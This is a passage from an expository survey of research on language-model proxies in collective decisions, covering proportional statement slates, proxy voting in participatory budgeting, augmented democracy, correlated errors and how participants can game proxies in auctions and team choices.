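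When opinions have more structure, the process can query random samples of participants, and the sample size does not grow with the population. For example, if opinions vary along three dimensions, choosing a slate of five statements with a one-in-a-million risk of failure requires a sample of about 12,000 people, multiplied by a constant that is not specified in the proof. A sample of that size is a small part of a national electorate, but its members' opinions would still make a very long prompt.

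### One hundred opinions on abortion

Fish and colleagues tried the process on US opinion about abortion in August 2024. An earlier version of the paper used a survey about chatbot personalisation. They recruited 100 US residents through Prolific, matching the sample to the national population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants each answered four open questions and summed up their position in three sentences. Participants also rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") through 3 ("well") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating.

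The proxies ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. To test them, the researchers hid one of a participant's five ratings, gave the model everything else the person had written, and asked it to predict the missing rating. Repeating this for every rating produced 500 predictions, with an average error of 0.93 points. When two true ratings differed, the model predicted their order correctly 86.7 percent of the time. It did nearly as well, at 83.3 percent, when both ratings were of the same statement, so it was not just recognising popular statements.

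The task was probably easier than predicting choices between closely matched lotteries, because the five examples expressed clearly different positions and the model was given the person's ratings of the other four. These participants never saw the process's final statements, so nobody knows how accurate the proxies were on those.

Writing statements was harder, because when the researchers put the whole generative query into one prompt, the model mostly ignored r and had trouble finding people who could agree. They therefore had the model rate each participant's agreement with 50 points taken from summaries of the survey answers, and used a conventional clustering algorithm to group people with similar ratings. The model then wrote a statement for each group, and the researchers used discriminative queries to pick the best one.

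Three of the five final statements are nearly identical and say that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. One says that it should be illegal in most cases. The last opposes abortion as birth control, accepts it when the woman's life is in danger or early in a pregnancy caused by rape or incest, and calls for better education. About 8 of the 100 participants had favoured an example statement that allowed abortion in the first trimester and restricted it afterwards. No final statement resembles that one, but a group of 8 is too small to be entitled to a statement.

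To check the slate, the researchers recruited another 100 residents to rate its five statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written from the same survey answers in response to a single prompt. For each slate, they then matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

| Result in the second sample | Slate from the process | Slate from a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
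| Average rating of own matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who rated it 6 ("exceptionally") | 54 | 50 |
| People who rated it 5 ("excellently") | 30 | 28 |
| People who rated it below 3 ("well") | 1 | 3 |
| Largest coalition that preferred a statement from the other slate | 5 | 9 |

The process did better on every measure, but only by small margins. With a single prompt, 78 people said they were represented "excellently" or better, compared with 84 for the process, so most of this success did not require the algorithm. Abortion may also be an unusually easy topic for a language model, because Americans have written so much about it.

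The last row of the table counts people who would all rate one statement from the other slate at some level and rate their own match below that level. A violation takes 20 people, and neither slate reached that number. Fish and colleagues call this check inconclusive because it covers only the statements people rated, but their data support a stronger conclusion. Only 16 people rated their own match below 5, so no possible statement could produce a violation at level 5 or lower. A violation is possible only if at least 20 of the 46 people who rated their match below 6 would all give some other statement a 6. The same argument can't rule out a violation at level 5 for the single-prompt slate, because 22 people rated their match below 5.

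This evidence is the best in the study because it comes from real ratings. But it concerns only the slate, since the people in the second sample had no proxies. Nobody asked the first 100 participants whether the statements written from their answers represented them.

### Statements with a price

Fixing the number of statements in a slate has two practical drawbacks. Somebody has to choose the number in advance, and the slate can still be short or very long. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, instead limit the total number of words in the slate. With 80 participants and a 160-word limit, each person controls two words, so a 20-word statement needs ten supporters.

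The budget also makes the slate reflect how common each view is. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite. A slate with one statement of equal length for each side would satisfy the original form of justified representation, but readers would think opinion was evenly split. When a statement's length counts against the budget and the groups are balanced, statements for the majority view have to take up nine-tenths of the words.

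The new process starts at the highest rating level. For each length on a list of possible lengths, it looks for the statement that the most people would rate at that level or above. If the statement has enough supporters for its length, the process adds it to the slate and sets aside the supporters counted toward that requirement. When no length yields a statement with enough supporters, the process lowers the level and repeats the search.

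Working in this order allowed Boehmer and colleagues to prove how much of the guarantee still holds when the model makes mistakes. They describe the mistakes with four numbers. Predicted ratings may be wrong by up to β points. A generated statement may have only a fraction γ of the supporters that the best one would have, and those supporters may like it up to δ points less. The model may also overlook statements longer than a fraction μ of the length limit.

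The guarantee then weakens. To have a claim, a coalition must be 1/(γμ) times as large, and every member's match must fall more than 2β + δ points below the level θ on which the coalition agrees. Errors in predicted ratings count twice because the process can underrate the statement a person would have liked and overrate the one it chooses instead.

If β and δ were 1 and γ and μ were 0.8 in the town's case, a group would need eight residents instead of five to have a claim. Eight residents would have a complaint if, for example, they all rated some statement at 6 and all rated their own matches below 3. The four drivers and Gita would be too few to have any protection, even if they agreed completely.

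β is the largest error for any person and any statement, so an average error of 0.93 says little about it. On a scale from 1 to 6, a single prediction that is wrong by three points would make 2β equal to 6, which is more than the whole length of the scale, and the theorem would no longer rule anything out. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no other process can reduce the 2β + δ in the worst case.

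In simulations with 60 artificial participants and random errors, the slates stayed far inside the theorem's worst-case limits but often broke the original, exact guarantee. With errors of up to one point on a scale with a maximum of 12.5, and γ and μ at 0.85, the more thorough version of the process violated the exact guarantee in 45 of 100 simulated populations. There were no violations when the answers were perfect.

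### PROSE and its results

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version with GPT-4o called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine). Fish and colleagues' proxies needed a detailed survey with example ratings, but PROSE needs only a word budget and a text from each person. Because the model tended to rate short, generic statements too highly, PROSE prompts it for two scores from 1 to 6, one for agreement and one for how many of the person's own details the statement includes. PROSE then subtracts up to one point from the agreement score for missing details.

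The researchers tried it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, two about a contraceptive pill and one about a weight-loss drug, with a budget of 160 words each. A fourth set contained comments from 41 people in a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, a city in Kentucky, with a budget of 164 words. They compared PROSE with four simpler methods:

| Method | Pill, all ratings | Pill, mostly extreme ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
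|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| Clustering, then one statement per cluster | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Single prompt with everyone's texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| Single prompt without the texts | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

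The first number in each cell is the average predicted rating, from 1 to 6, of a person's matched statement. The percentage is the share of 100 sampled alternative statements that would give some coalition grounds for complaint.

PROSE had the best figures on all four sets. Boehmer and colleagues describe the gains in average rating as statistically significant, but their own tests show two exceptions among the sixteen comparisons, both for the weight-loss drug. On that set, a prompt containing no reviews scored 3.15, against 3.39 for PROSE. GPT-4o could apparently produce roughly what people say about the drug without seeing the reviews, so a good score on that set is weak evidence that a method used these 80 reviewers' opinions.

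The slates are repetitive and fragmented. The one for Bowling Green contains 19 statements, six of them about traffic. According to the researchers, this happens when a long statement about traffic narrowly misses the support it needs at a high level. A shorter version then wins over a few of its supporters, and the process sets them aside. When the level drops, the long statement has too few supporters left to be selected, and the cycle repeats. Some of the shortest statements, such as "Disappointing," carry almost no information.

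A more serious weakness is that no person rated any of these slates. The ratings in the table are also GPT-4o's predictions, made with a different prompt that had the model reason step by step. The researchers checked both prompts against real votes from 51 participants in the full Bowling Green discussion. With each prompt, the average prediction for 84 percent of participants was higher for five statements they had voted for than for five they had voted against.

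That test is easy to pass, because averages over five statements hide many individual errors, yet each prompt failed it for eight people. The two prompts' estimates of how strongly each person distinguished between the two groups of statements were also only weakly correlated (0.13). At least one of the prompts must have measured this poorly, since two accurate measures of the same thing should agree. Boehmer and colleagues instead take the low correlation as a sign that the evaluation was independent of PROSE.

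The violations in the table also suggest that a slate can be proportional according to one prediction of what people think and not according to another. The process is designed to prevent such violations, and PROSE had itself generated the sampled alternatives and could have used them. Many of the violations probably arose because the second prompt predicted different ratings from the first.

### Errors that matter for a group

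A guarantee about predicted agreement applies to people only as far as the predictions are right. A violation requires at least n/k people who agree with each other and all have poor matches. Scattered mistakes will seldom produce that, so the main danger is that the model is wrong about a whole group.

Suppose Gita sides with the drivers, so that five of the ten residents want the car park and have a claim to a statement. All five wrote that the lot should "be useful to everybody". If the model interprets this as support for a park, it will predict high ratings for a park from all ten residents, and both statements will call for one. Five people will then have no statement that represents them, and the process cannot detect this because the statements and the predicted ratings used to judge them rest on the same misreading.

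Average accuracy can hide such a failure. In a survey of 100 people, an average error of 0.93 could mean perfect predictions for 80 people and an average error of 4.65 for the other 20, a group just large enough to claim one of five statements. The abortion data rule out such an extreme split, since the model rarely reversed two ratings more than one step apart, but they don't rule out a milder one. Neither paper reports whether predictions were less accurate for people with particular views, although both warn that the model may be biased against some viewpoints.

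In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to chatbots that consult simulated people before answering a contentious question. They reject the earlier method as too slow because generative queries take many calls to a model. (PROSE needed 31 to 65 minutes per slate.) Their method picks a few simulated people, perhaps 10 out of 1,000, whose answers approximately represent a much larger population. The quality of the approximation depends on how closely the simulations resemble the real people. As in the earlier work, the experiments don't test that resemblance. They measure only how well the chosen few represent the other simulations.

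Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on each other's statements as well as on the slate, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a violation. The model's errors could then do no more harm than an ordinary vote would. However, a full check with 100 participants would require each person to rate about 100 statements, and *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that people on platforms such as Polis evaluate only a small fraction of the statements.

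The definition also allows an easier check, in which the organisers show each participant only the statement that the process matched to them and ask for a rating. If fewer than n/k people rate their match below some level, no coalition can have a complaint at that level, whatever other statements anyone might write. The town would need ten ratings. If five or more were low, the organisers would know whose descriptions to read again.

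## Predicting votes and standing in for absent participants

Many public decisions end in a vote, but some people will be away or won't have time to study the options. A proxy could vote for them. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose that a good proxy should leave the outcome equivalent when it replaces a person, a criterion they first presented in 2023. The proxy may answer differently from the person, as long as everyone can expect to like the result as much as if the person had taken part.

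### Copying answers or preserving outcomes

Suppose Hana, Ivo and Jo vote on whether to build a park, and the majority decides. Hana wants the park but is away, and her proxy wrongly votes against it. If Ivo and Jo both vote for the park, it wins two to one instead of three to none, so the mistake doesn't change the outcome. If Ivo votes for it and Jo against, the park loses two to one, when a correct vote from the proxy would have made it win. A match rate counts both mistakes equally, while outcome equivalence counts only the second.

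Jarrett and colleagues think that copying each answer is too strict a standard in one way and too lenient in another. It penalises differences in wording that have no effect on the result. But when a process has several steps, a slightly wrong answer can change what everyone responds to next, and small differences can add up. They therefore compare payoffs, meaning how much each participant likes the final outcome:

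gap = the largest difference, over a chosen set of mechanisms and payoff functions, between the expected payoffs with the people and with their proxies

A proxy can also have a small gap because the person had little influence. Suppose every voter is equally likely to vote either way. Ivo and Jo then disagree half the time, and only then does Hana's vote decide the result, so a proxy for her that is wrong in 20 percent of votes changes the result in 10 percent. With 101 voters, the other 100 split evenly only about 8 percent of the time. A proxy that votes at random would then change the result in about 4 percent of votes, even though it contains no information about Hana.

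Taking the largest difference across several mechanisms helps only if some of them give one person's vote a lot of weight. Replacing everybody at once reveals more, and Jarrett and colleagues tried both.

### Stand-ins in a written discussion

The data came from 1,662 online discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five people considered a political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a statement that the group might accept. The participants then wrote critiques of the draft, and the mediator revised it.

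The proxies wrote only the critiques. Each received the person's opinion on the question and what the person had written about other questions. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind model, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, taught the models to copy real critiques, so outcome equivalence served only as a test. The researchers tested the models on 330 discussions in which all the people and questions were new to them.

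The participants' estimated agreement with the final statement fell significantly when models without fine-tuning wrote the critiques. It fell little or not at all with the fine-tuned models, whether they replaced one person or the whole group. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, also compared the final statements with those based on the real critiques. Even the worst proxy came within 13 percentage points of the best possible score when only one critique was artificial, but it fell 30 points short when all of them were. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the mediator, which tends to disregard unusual critiques. One bad proxy therefore does little harm, but a person with an unusual objection also has little influence.

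Participants' writing on other questions improved the proxies' predictions of their critiques far more than their age, education, party and other personal details did. Adding those details to the writing made almost no difference.

No participant judged any of these results, and a small language model estimated the agreement scores. The test averaged the changes, so one person's gain could apparently hide another's loss. The proxies also had an easy task, since they already had the person's opinion on the question. Jarrett and colleagues intend the proxies for simulations that help improve a decision process, and do not recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

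### Ballots for a city budget

Most research on proxy ballots concerns participatory budgeting, in which a city sets aside a fixed sum and residents vote on which projects to fund. The result depends on how the city counts the votes. Suppose ten residents vote on how to spend $10,000. Six want a path resurfaced for $9,000, five of those six also want benches for $3,000, and the other four want trees for $4,000.

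The usual method, utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular projects first for as long as the money lasts. The path wins and leaves only $1,000, too little for any other project. Another method, equal shares, gives each resident $1,000 to spend on projects they voted for. The path's supporters have only $6,000 between them, so they can't afford it. The five who want benches can pay $600 each, and the four who want trees can pay $1,000 each, so both projects win. Equal shares gives smaller groups a say over part of the budget, much as the proportional slates did with statements.

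*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared the ballots of 180 students in Zurich with ballots from two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's LLaMA-2 70B. The students had voted in an online experiment on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs, with 24 possible projects to choose from. In the main comparison, each ballot named five projects. The researchers first told each model only that it was a university student in Zurich. They then added a profile of each student, based on the student's district, their ratings of culture, nature and transport projects, and how much they cared about location and cost.

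| Source of the ballots | Similarity to the student's own ballot | Agreement with the students' overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, no profile | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2, with profile | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4, no profile | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, with profile | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Random choice (calculated) | 0.13 | 0 |

The middle column is the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one. Two ballots that share two of their five projects score 0.25, and two that share three score 0.43, so even the best proxies typically got only two or three projects right. The last column is Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement between rankings used in the course-assignment study. A value of 0.54 means 77 percent of pairs of projects were in the same order in both rankings. The proxies therefore predicted the group result considerably better than the individual ballots,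 which is the main argument for letting them vote.

But the models also made the same errors on many ballots. Without profiles, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, especially cycling ones, possibly because it relied on a stereotype of students. LLaMA-2 favoured cheap projects and ones for children. Profiles made GPT-4's choices more varied, but they also made it overstate how much the students favoured their own district and their favourite type of project. The students gave these nearly half of their votes, and GPT-4 gave them even more. It applied the profile as a rule, whereas the students were also willing to vote for projects that mainly benefited others.

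The model's ballots were also too similar. Without profiles, two GPT-4 ballots typically shared three or four of their five projects. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. This made the ballots much more varied but didn't reproduce the real differences between people, and agreement with the students' ranking fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.37.

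The form of the ballot affected the models more than the students. When the researchers changed the ballot from a choice of five projects to a ranking, to points or to unlimited approvals, the students' overall rankings stayed similar, with an average tau of 0.81. The average was 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2, which often gave out more than the ten points allowed. Reordering or renumbering the listed projects moved some of them far up or down in the results. The models gave convincing reasons for their individual choices, so the problem became visible only when the researchers added up the votes.

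### Replacing voters who stay away

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, examined how the counting method affects the result when ballots are this inaccurate. They simulated 363 elections based on three sets of real choices: votes in US presidential elections, votes in a 2023 participatory budgeting election in Aarau, Switzerland, which was counted by equal shares, and Aarau residents' answers to a survey before that vote about five hypothetical projects. They gave six language models each voter's personal details and, for Aarau, the types of project the voter preferred, and collected the models' ballots in 2023 and 2025.

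| Vote | Options | Voters with usable profiles | Consistency of individual ballots (%) | Random single choice (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential elections | 2 | about 17,010 | 84.5 | 50 |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 3,314 | 28.0 | 20 |
| Aarau vote | 33 | 505 | 5.7 | 3 |

Consistency here is the share of a person's preferences between pairs of options that the model's ballot reproduces. The Aarau figures are averages over several ballot formats, so the last column only roughly indicates the consistency expected by chance, but the ballots for the 33 projects seem to have been little better than random ones. The US result is less impressive than it looks because the profiles stated people's ideology and whether they identified as Democrats or Republicans.

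The collective results were much closer. With equal shares and a second proportional method, the winners chosen by people and by proxies were 69.9 percent consistent on average. That was 31.6 percent higher than with the greedy method, and 22.8 percent higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners. They conclude that fair counting methods make elections resilient to the errors of AI voters.

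Some of that resilience does not come from the proxies. Majumdar and colleagues explain that cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so they tend to win whoever votes. In Aarau, 84 percent of the winning projects would still have won if 80 percent of the voters had stayed at home. Any proxy looks good when the mechanism reacts little to individual reports, as with the mediator that disregarded unusual critiques. A test with random ballots, or with the proxies' ballots swapped between voters, would show how much of the 69.9 percent depends on predicting what people want.

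The researchers also simulated low turnout. They identified Aarau voters with little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions, removed them from the count, and then added proxies in their place. Their measure of success was how much of the damage the proxies repaired:

recovery = (consistency with proxies − consistency without them) / (1 − consistency without them)

Recovery is the share of lost consistency that proxies restore. If removing voters lowers the consistency of the outcome from 100 to 60 percent and adding proxies raises it to 80 percent, recovery is 50 percent. Under equal shares, recovery was up to 50 percent higher with proxies for voters with little interest in politics than with proxies for randomly chosen voters. It was about 40 percent higher for voters with weak digital skills and about 25 percent higher for those with low trust. On average,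 proxies for these groups corrected the result for only 0.71 more projects than proxies for randomly chosen voters under equal shares, and 0.47 more under the greedy method.

The voters treated as abstainers had taken part in an unusual local vote and filled in a survey, and the researchers removed them because they fitted a profile. People who skip both the vote and the survey may want different things, and nobody would have their stated preferences to put in a prompt. That is a serious problem, because leaving out voters' preferred types of project reduced consistency more than leaving out any other information.

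More advanced models did not help much. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, performed about as well as GPT-3.5, and a conventional neural network trained on the same personal details did slightly better than the language models. The main limit was probably that the profiles revealed little about how people would choose among 33 projects.

Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, gave models the projects, the budget and each voter's age, sex and education, but no votes, and asked for a list of projects to fund. They used 24 budgets of $400,000 or $500,000, with about 75 voters each, and tested Llama 3.1, an Nvidia version of it and Qwen2.5. The models' choices were competitive with those they made from the actual votes, and sometimes better. This comparison is a poor measure of how well they predicted anyone's vote, because a model may handle a table of votes badly,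 whereas an ordinary program can count votes without error. A model can also produce a popular budget by guessing sensibly what people generally like, which would satisfy a loose test of outcome equivalence without representing anybody in particular.

### Voting on policies instead of parties

Proxies could also change what people vote on. In a representative democracy, people choose between parties or candidates, each with a fixed bundle of policies. A left-wing voter who wants lower taxes has no party that offers exactly this combination. In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which each citizen could have a software agent that votes on individual policies, because there are too many for most people to study.

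In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested whether language models could predict people's policy choices, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The data came from a website where 267 volunteers compared pairs of policies from the candidates' programmes. The 67 policies make 2,211 possible pairs, and the average volunteer compared about 33 of them. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the answers of half the volunteers and had the models predict the choices of the other half. The prompt gave each person's age group, sex, education, political orientation, city and state, and whether they lived in an urban or rural area.

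LLaMA-2 7B predicted 76.7 percent of choices correctly, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 percent, Mistral 7B 69.4 percent and Falcon 7B 69.3 percent. The other two models were LLaMA-3 8B and Gemma 7B. The main comparison was with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always prefer policies from Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's programme and conservatives always prefer those from Jair Bolsonaro's. The models did better than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's policies over one that was not in his programme, every model was right at least 80 percent of the time, against 71 percent for the rule. The models were also right in 65 to 77 percent of choices between two policies from the same programme, where the rule makes no prediction.

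Gudiño and colleagues describe these models as a step towards personal "digital twins", but in this test two people with the same six characteristics would have had the same twin. Fine-tuning may mainly have taught the models which policies are popular. A policy with support across parties, such as internet access in public schools, would win most of its comparisons, and the bundle rule does not account for such broad support. A stronger baseline would have been a rule that always picks the policy that did better among the first half of the volunteers.

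Accuracy also varied between groups. All six models predicted the choices of left-wing people better than those of conservatives and centrists, and did better with college graduates than with other people. The sample contained more left-wing people, but that doesn't fully explain the political gap, because the researchers had balanced the groups before training. Three models did better with younger people. Some models did better with men and others with women. Several models also changed many of their answers when the two policies swapped places.

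The models' predictions helped estimate the preferences of the group as a whole. The researchers calculated each policy's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won, and tested how well a small sample could predict the win rates among all 267 volunteers. A sample of 5 percent, or about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in win rates. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised this to about 75 percent. With a quarter of the volunteers, the improvement was only 7 to 10 percentage points, so the proxies helped most when there were few real answers. Changing the personal details in the prompt made little difference, which again suggests that the models had learned what most people want.

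These models are now several generations old. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), presents the same experiment with the same six models, so it doesn't show whether newer models are more accurate or treat groups more evenly. Gudiño-Rosero also extends the idea to organisations by combining proxies for Swiss lawmakers to represent their parties.

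### When errors cancel out

The Zurich and Brazilian results show that poor individual predictions can together give a reasonable picture of a group. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a park, with 600 for it and 400 against. Each person's proxy is right 70 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. On average, 420 of the supporters' proxies and 120 of the opponents' proxies vote for the park, for a total of 540. The proxies get an average of 300 votes wrong, but the chance that the park fails to win a majority is only about 3 in 1,000.

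The errors do not cancel completely, because the larger side has more votes to lose. If s is the true share of support and a is the accuracy of the proxies, the expected share of their votes is

½ + (2a − 1)(s − ½)

At 70 percent accuracy, a lead of 20 percentage points shrinks to 8. If the true result were 510 to 490, the proxies' combined vote would pick the wrong side almost 40 percent of the time. Random errors are therefore tolerable only when the vote is not close. Methods that divide up a budget also depend on the size of each group, and these errors make majorities look smaller than they are.

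Errors shared by a group are much more dangerous than independent ones, as in the choice of statements. Suppose the proxies in the park vote are right about everyone except 101 supporters, whom the model takes for opponents. The park then gets 499 votes and loses, even though the proxies are 89.9 percent accurate. The proxies with independent errors almost always give the right result at 70 percent accuracy.

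More voters would not help. If the errors of any two proxies have a correlation of ρ, the average of n proxies is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, a thousand proxies are worth about 20, and no number of proxies can be worth more than 20. Some correlation is likely when everybody's proxy runs on the same model, as GPT-4's enthusiasm for cycling projects suggests.

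The only evidence here on whether using several models reduces the problem comes from Gudiño and colleagues, who combined the predictions of their six models by majority vote and found that this worked no better than a single model. The models may have had the same biases, or the personal details may have been too limited for any of them to do better.

Even independent errors can change a result if they are more common on one side. Suppose 480 left-wing voters want one policy and 520 conservatives want another, and the proxies correctly predict the votes of 80 percent of the left-wing voters and 65 percent of the conservatives. The left-wing policy gets 384 votes from its own supporters and 182 from conservatives whose votes were predicted wrongly, so it wins with 566. These accuracy figures are invented, but Gudiño and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in all six models.

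The same distinction determines whether proxies can make up for low turnout. Suppose 600 of the town's 1,000 residents want a new bus route. Only 500 residents vote, and supporters are less likely to vote, perhaps because many of them work in the evening. Of the 500 nonvoters, 380 want the route and 120 do not.

| Who is counted | For the bus route | Against |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 600 | 400 |
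| Only the people who voted | 220 | 280 |
| Voters, plus proxies with random errors (70% accurate) | 522 | 478 |
| Voters, plus proxies that misread only supporters (68% accurate) | 440 | 560 |

When the model's errors are random, its predictions still reflect the non-voters' real preferences well enough to correct the result. In the last row, the model has learned from the people who voted and predicts the same 44 percent support for the route among the rest. It mistakes 160 supporters for opponents but classifies every opponent correctly. Its accuracy is almost the same as in the row above, but the proxies only repeat the voters' opinion, and the route loses by 120 votes instead of 60. The result also looks more legitimate, because it appears to include everyone.

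The town cannot detect this error by checking the proxies' accuracy among people who voted. It would have to ask some of the people who stayed away. If 100 randomly chosen non-voters gave their own answers, about 76 would support the route, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the proxies' figure of 44 percent is wrong, and it would give the town a good estimate of what non-voters want without using any proxies.

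## How proxies change the ways to manipulate an outcome

The errors in the bus-route vote were accidental, and nobody in the town tried to exploit them. But a participant who knows how a proxy errs can choose a description that takes advantage of the error. This can get them a better outcome even under rules that give people no reason to lie when they report for themselves.

### A strategyproof auction with a proxy in front

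Honest bidding is best in a second-price auction because your bid decides whether you win but not what you pay. Suppose a proxy bids for Kira on a single item and reports the average of the value she states and a typical value of 4:

report = (stated value + 4) / 2

The item is worth 10 to Kira, and her only rival bids 8. If she tells the proxy the truth, it reports 7 and she loses. If she claims 16, it reports 10, so she wins, pays 8 and gains 2. The auction is still strategyproof, but Kira now chooses what to tell the proxy instead of what to bid, and she does better by overstating her value than by telling the truth.

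People who value the item at less than 4 have the opposite incentive. The proxy reports 3 for someone who values it at 2, so that person could win and have to pay 2.50. Claiming a value of 0 would avoid the loss.

A designer who tunes a proxy for accuracy may well arrive at a formula like this one, because pulling noisy statements towards a typical value can reduce the average error. But the gain in accuracy depends on people not changing their statements in response to the formula. If the designer notices the exaggeration and cuts the weight on stated values to a quarter, Kira has to claim 28 to get a report of 10. If she is honest, the proxy reports only 5.50.

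Mechanisms that use only rankings have the same problem. Suppose Leo rates a survey task at 7 and a puzzle at 6, while typical ratings are 4 and 8. A proxy that averages the two sets of ratings gives the survey 5.5 and the puzzle 7, so it ranks the puzzle first. Under random serial dictatorship, Leo could then get the puzzle even though the survey was still available. If he claims to rate the puzzle at 1, its average falls to 4.5 and the proxy correctly ranks the survey first.

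In a strategyproof mechanism, honest description is again the best choice if the proxy turns it into the participant's true valuation, because no other report can do better. For random serial dictatorship, the proxy only needs to get the participant's order of preference right. Even a proxy that gets the valuation wrong doesn't encourage lies if no other description would lead to a better report. For example, a proxy that reports 7 for Kira whatever she says doesn't help her, but it gives her no reason to exaggerate.

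Being right on average is not enough. Suppose the proxy adds or subtracts 2 at random from whatever Kira states, and the rival is equally likely to bid 9 or 11. If she honestly says 10, her gains and losses cancel out and her average gain is 0. If she says 8 or 12, it is 0.25. (If the rival's bid were equally likely to fall anywhere over a wide enough range, honesty would be best.)

Her statement should also have no effect on anyone else's report. Suppose the proxies take the average of both bidders' stated values as the typical value. If Kira says 10 and the rival says 8, the reports are 9.50 and 8.50, and she pays 8.50. If she says 9, she still wins but pays only 8.25, because her lower statement also lowers the rival's report.

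The simplest remedy is to let Kira see the report and change it before it becomes binding. She can then replace the 7 with 10, so she has no need to exaggerate. She can easily check one number, but not a valuation of 63 bundles. Huang and colleagues set the problem aside in their auction by cutting inferred values by a quarter and assuming that bidders communicate truthfully.

### How much to tell a proxy

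Participants can also influence a proxy without lying, by choosing how much to tell it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this choice as a game between two team members, Alice and Bob. Each has a preferred point on a line, such as how sociable a weekend activity should be. The language model starts with a prior, an assumption about what people in general want. On average, each proxy learns

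w × true preference + (1 − w) × prior

Kira's proxy used this formula with a weight w of one half. Here w rises from 0 for members who reveal nothing to 1 for those who reveal everything. Revealing takes effort, which grows without limit as a member approaches full disclosure. The team's decision is the midpoint between the two learned preferences. A member's loss is the squared distance from the decision to their own preference, plus the effort of revealing.

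In their simulations, Chen and colleagues set w equal to the share revealed, α, and the cost to −ln(1 − α). With the prior at 0 and Alice's preference at 3, she reveals information until a little more would cost as much as it gains. If T is the team's decision, this happens when

3 × (3 − T) = 1 / (1 − α)

The further the decision is from what she wants, the more she gains by moving it. If Bob wants the opposite, each thing he reveals pushes the decision away from what she wants, so she reveals more in response. If he wants the same thing, what he reveals moves the decision toward it, so she can reveal less. The table shows the equilibrium for three versions of Bob. In equilibrium, neither can do better by changing how much they reveal.

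| | Bob at −3 (opposed) | Bob at 3 (aligned) | Bob at 0.5 (near the prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share Alice reveals | 89% | 67% | 81% |
| Share Bob reveals | 89% | 67% | 0% |
| Decision through proxies | 0 | 2 | 1.22 |
| Decision if both take part directly | 0 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Cost of taking part above which proxies are better for the team | 2.20 | 2.10 | 1.12 |

When the two parties disagree, they reveal more. Each spends 2.20 on revealing information, but the decision still ends up at 0, where it would have been if both had said nothing. When they agree completely, they leave too much to the prior and to each other, so the decision is one that neither wants. Both would be better off if they could commit to revealing 76 percent, but each would then be tempted to reveal less.

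The last row follows from a general condition. Taking part directly costs each member a fixed amount of effort, C, and produces the midpoint of their true preferences. Proxies give a lower total loss when

C > (distance between the two decisions)² + average cost of revealing

Proxies are worth using when taking part is laborious, when a little information is enough, or when people want roughly what the model already assumes. But they can benefit a member whom the model takes to be typical at the expense of an unusual one, which the total across members doesn't show. When Bob, the typical member, is at 0.5, proxies reduce his squared distance from the decision from 1.56 to 0.52 without any effort on his part. Alice's rises from 1.56 to 3.17, and she also has to spend effort revealing her preferences.

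The model leaves out lying, which may be reasonable if members share records such as viewing histories, but less so if they write their own descriptions. Its benchmark also assumes that people who take part directly are honest, but they have a motive to lie when the decision is an average. If Alice wants 3 and Bob honestly says −3, she can claim 9 to bring the average to 3. Direct participation would therefore probably do worse in practice than in the table.

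### When a language model reads the text and decides

In all these designs, the proxy produces a number or a ranking, and a fixed rule uses it to determine the outcome and any payments. A more radical design lets people write whatever they like and has a language model decide the outcome and the payments. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) describes a 2024 proposal of this kind by the same author, which it calls self-resolution. Self-resolution requires a very accurate model and participants whose information overlaps heavily.

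The newer paper looks at what can go wrong when such a system pays people for advice, such as which contractor to hire. If a single model reads the advice, picks the contractor, judges whether the work succeeded and sets the payments, an adviser's wording can influence how the model judges that advice. The paper does not dispute the earlier result.

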